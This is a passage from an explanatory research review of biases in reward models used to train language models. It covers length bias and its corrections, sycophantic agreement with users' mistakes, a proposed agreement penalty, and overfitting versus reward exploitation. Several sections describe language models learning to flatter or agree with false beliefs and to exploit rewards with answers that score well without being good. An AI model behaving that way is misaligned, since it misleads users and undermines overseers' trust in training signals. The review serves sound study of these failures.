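The straight-line corrections left most of the difference, while the fitted curve removed between two-thirds and nine-tenths of it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Zero difference may not be the right target, because the test labels come from raters with the same habit, so a reward model that scored answers only on quality should disagree more often with the labels that favor long answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may really tend to be longer.

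When the Gemma reward model picked the best of eight answers from a language model, its choices averaged 179 tokens without correction, 158 with the length penalty and 123 with FiMi-RM. The length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 62.91% without correction, 62.69% with the penalty and 66.68% with FiMi-RM.

Corrections for length bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer with a short correct answer, and then with a padded version of the same correct answer. An older model favored padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, penalized padding so much that they more often preferred the incorrect answer.

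Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal activations that separated long from short correct answers, and removed it. On a broad benchmark, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the older model. In one of the newer models it rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as expected if that model had been penalizing length. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

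Best-of-N is affected only by bias among answers to the same prompt, which a correction fitted to all prompts together can miss. Fein and colleagues used each reward model to choose among 64 answers per prompt. Their method reduced the average size of the correlation within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than an earlier correction based on the overall relation between length and reward.

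### Agreement is harder to correct

Removing a single direction did not fix the reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

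Retraining on edited examples had a similar difficulty. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) retrained reward models with added comparisons in which a deliberately wordy, vague or flattering answer lost. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across five such features. For flattery, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because even before retraining the models chose flattering answers less often than people did.

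Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. Their analysis uses the standard training objective, which favors answers with a high reward r but limits how far the language model can move from its starting point. The number β sets the weight on the reward. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its answers that correct the user. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

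For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of otherwise equal comparisons. Agreement then adds log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the score. With β = 10, this small bias in the labels causes training to raise the model's rate of agreement from 20% to about 65%.

The proposed penalty subtracts

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

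from the score of every agreeing answer, or nothing if λ is negative. In the example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the advantage exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. They did not train a language model with it, and the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Training could learn to exploit that detector's mistakes too.

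### Overfitting to the labels or exploiting the reward?

A reward model overfits when it memorizes its training comparisons and predicts new ones less accurately. A language model can exploit the reward, by producing answers that score well without being good, even when the reward model hasn't memorized anything. Shapira and colleagues derive their result for a reward model fitted to unlimited data.

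They also tested the prediction on real reward models. For each prompt containing a mistake, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the others. More labels from the same raters would not fix this, because the reward model has learned their preferences correctly.

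Reward models also overfit. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a catastrophic drop in reward-model performance during a second epoch on the same comparisons, so the developers used each set of comparisons for only one epoch. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives a reason why such short training can work. In a simple setting where all scores start equal, one training step ranks answers by their wins minus their losses, so an answer with only one lucky win cannot get a very high score.

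The two problems can interact. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured memorization much as Lim and colleagues did for pictures, by comparing reward models trained with and without each pair of answers. The models predicted the rater's choice well on unseen pairs when the rater had chosen the longer or more complex answer, but they had to memorize many of the exceptions. A reward model can therefore fit its training data well and still favor longer answers on new data, a bias that a language model can exploit. The study did not test any correction, and its results are associations.

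### Where the comparison breaks down

A picture can have several true complementary labels, but a comparison between two answers has only two possible labels, and one of them is wrong unless the answers tie. Most preference bias is therefore closer to label noise that depends on the item. Annotators can favor one true label over another only when the answers tie.

Preference labels also lack a reliable answer key like the one Wang and colleagues had. To count how often raters wrongly prefer a long answer, someone must first decide how much length should matter. This makes it hard to tell whether a length correction has removed a bias or a real preference. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation.

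Finally, a picture classifier only labels the photographs it receives, while a language model trained on a reward is optimized to produce answers that score highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that stronger optimization against a reward model first improved summaries and then made them worse. This pattern resembles overfitting in a classifier, but the reward model stays fixed throughout, so stopping the reward model's training earlier is a different remedy from limiting how far the language model is optimized against it.
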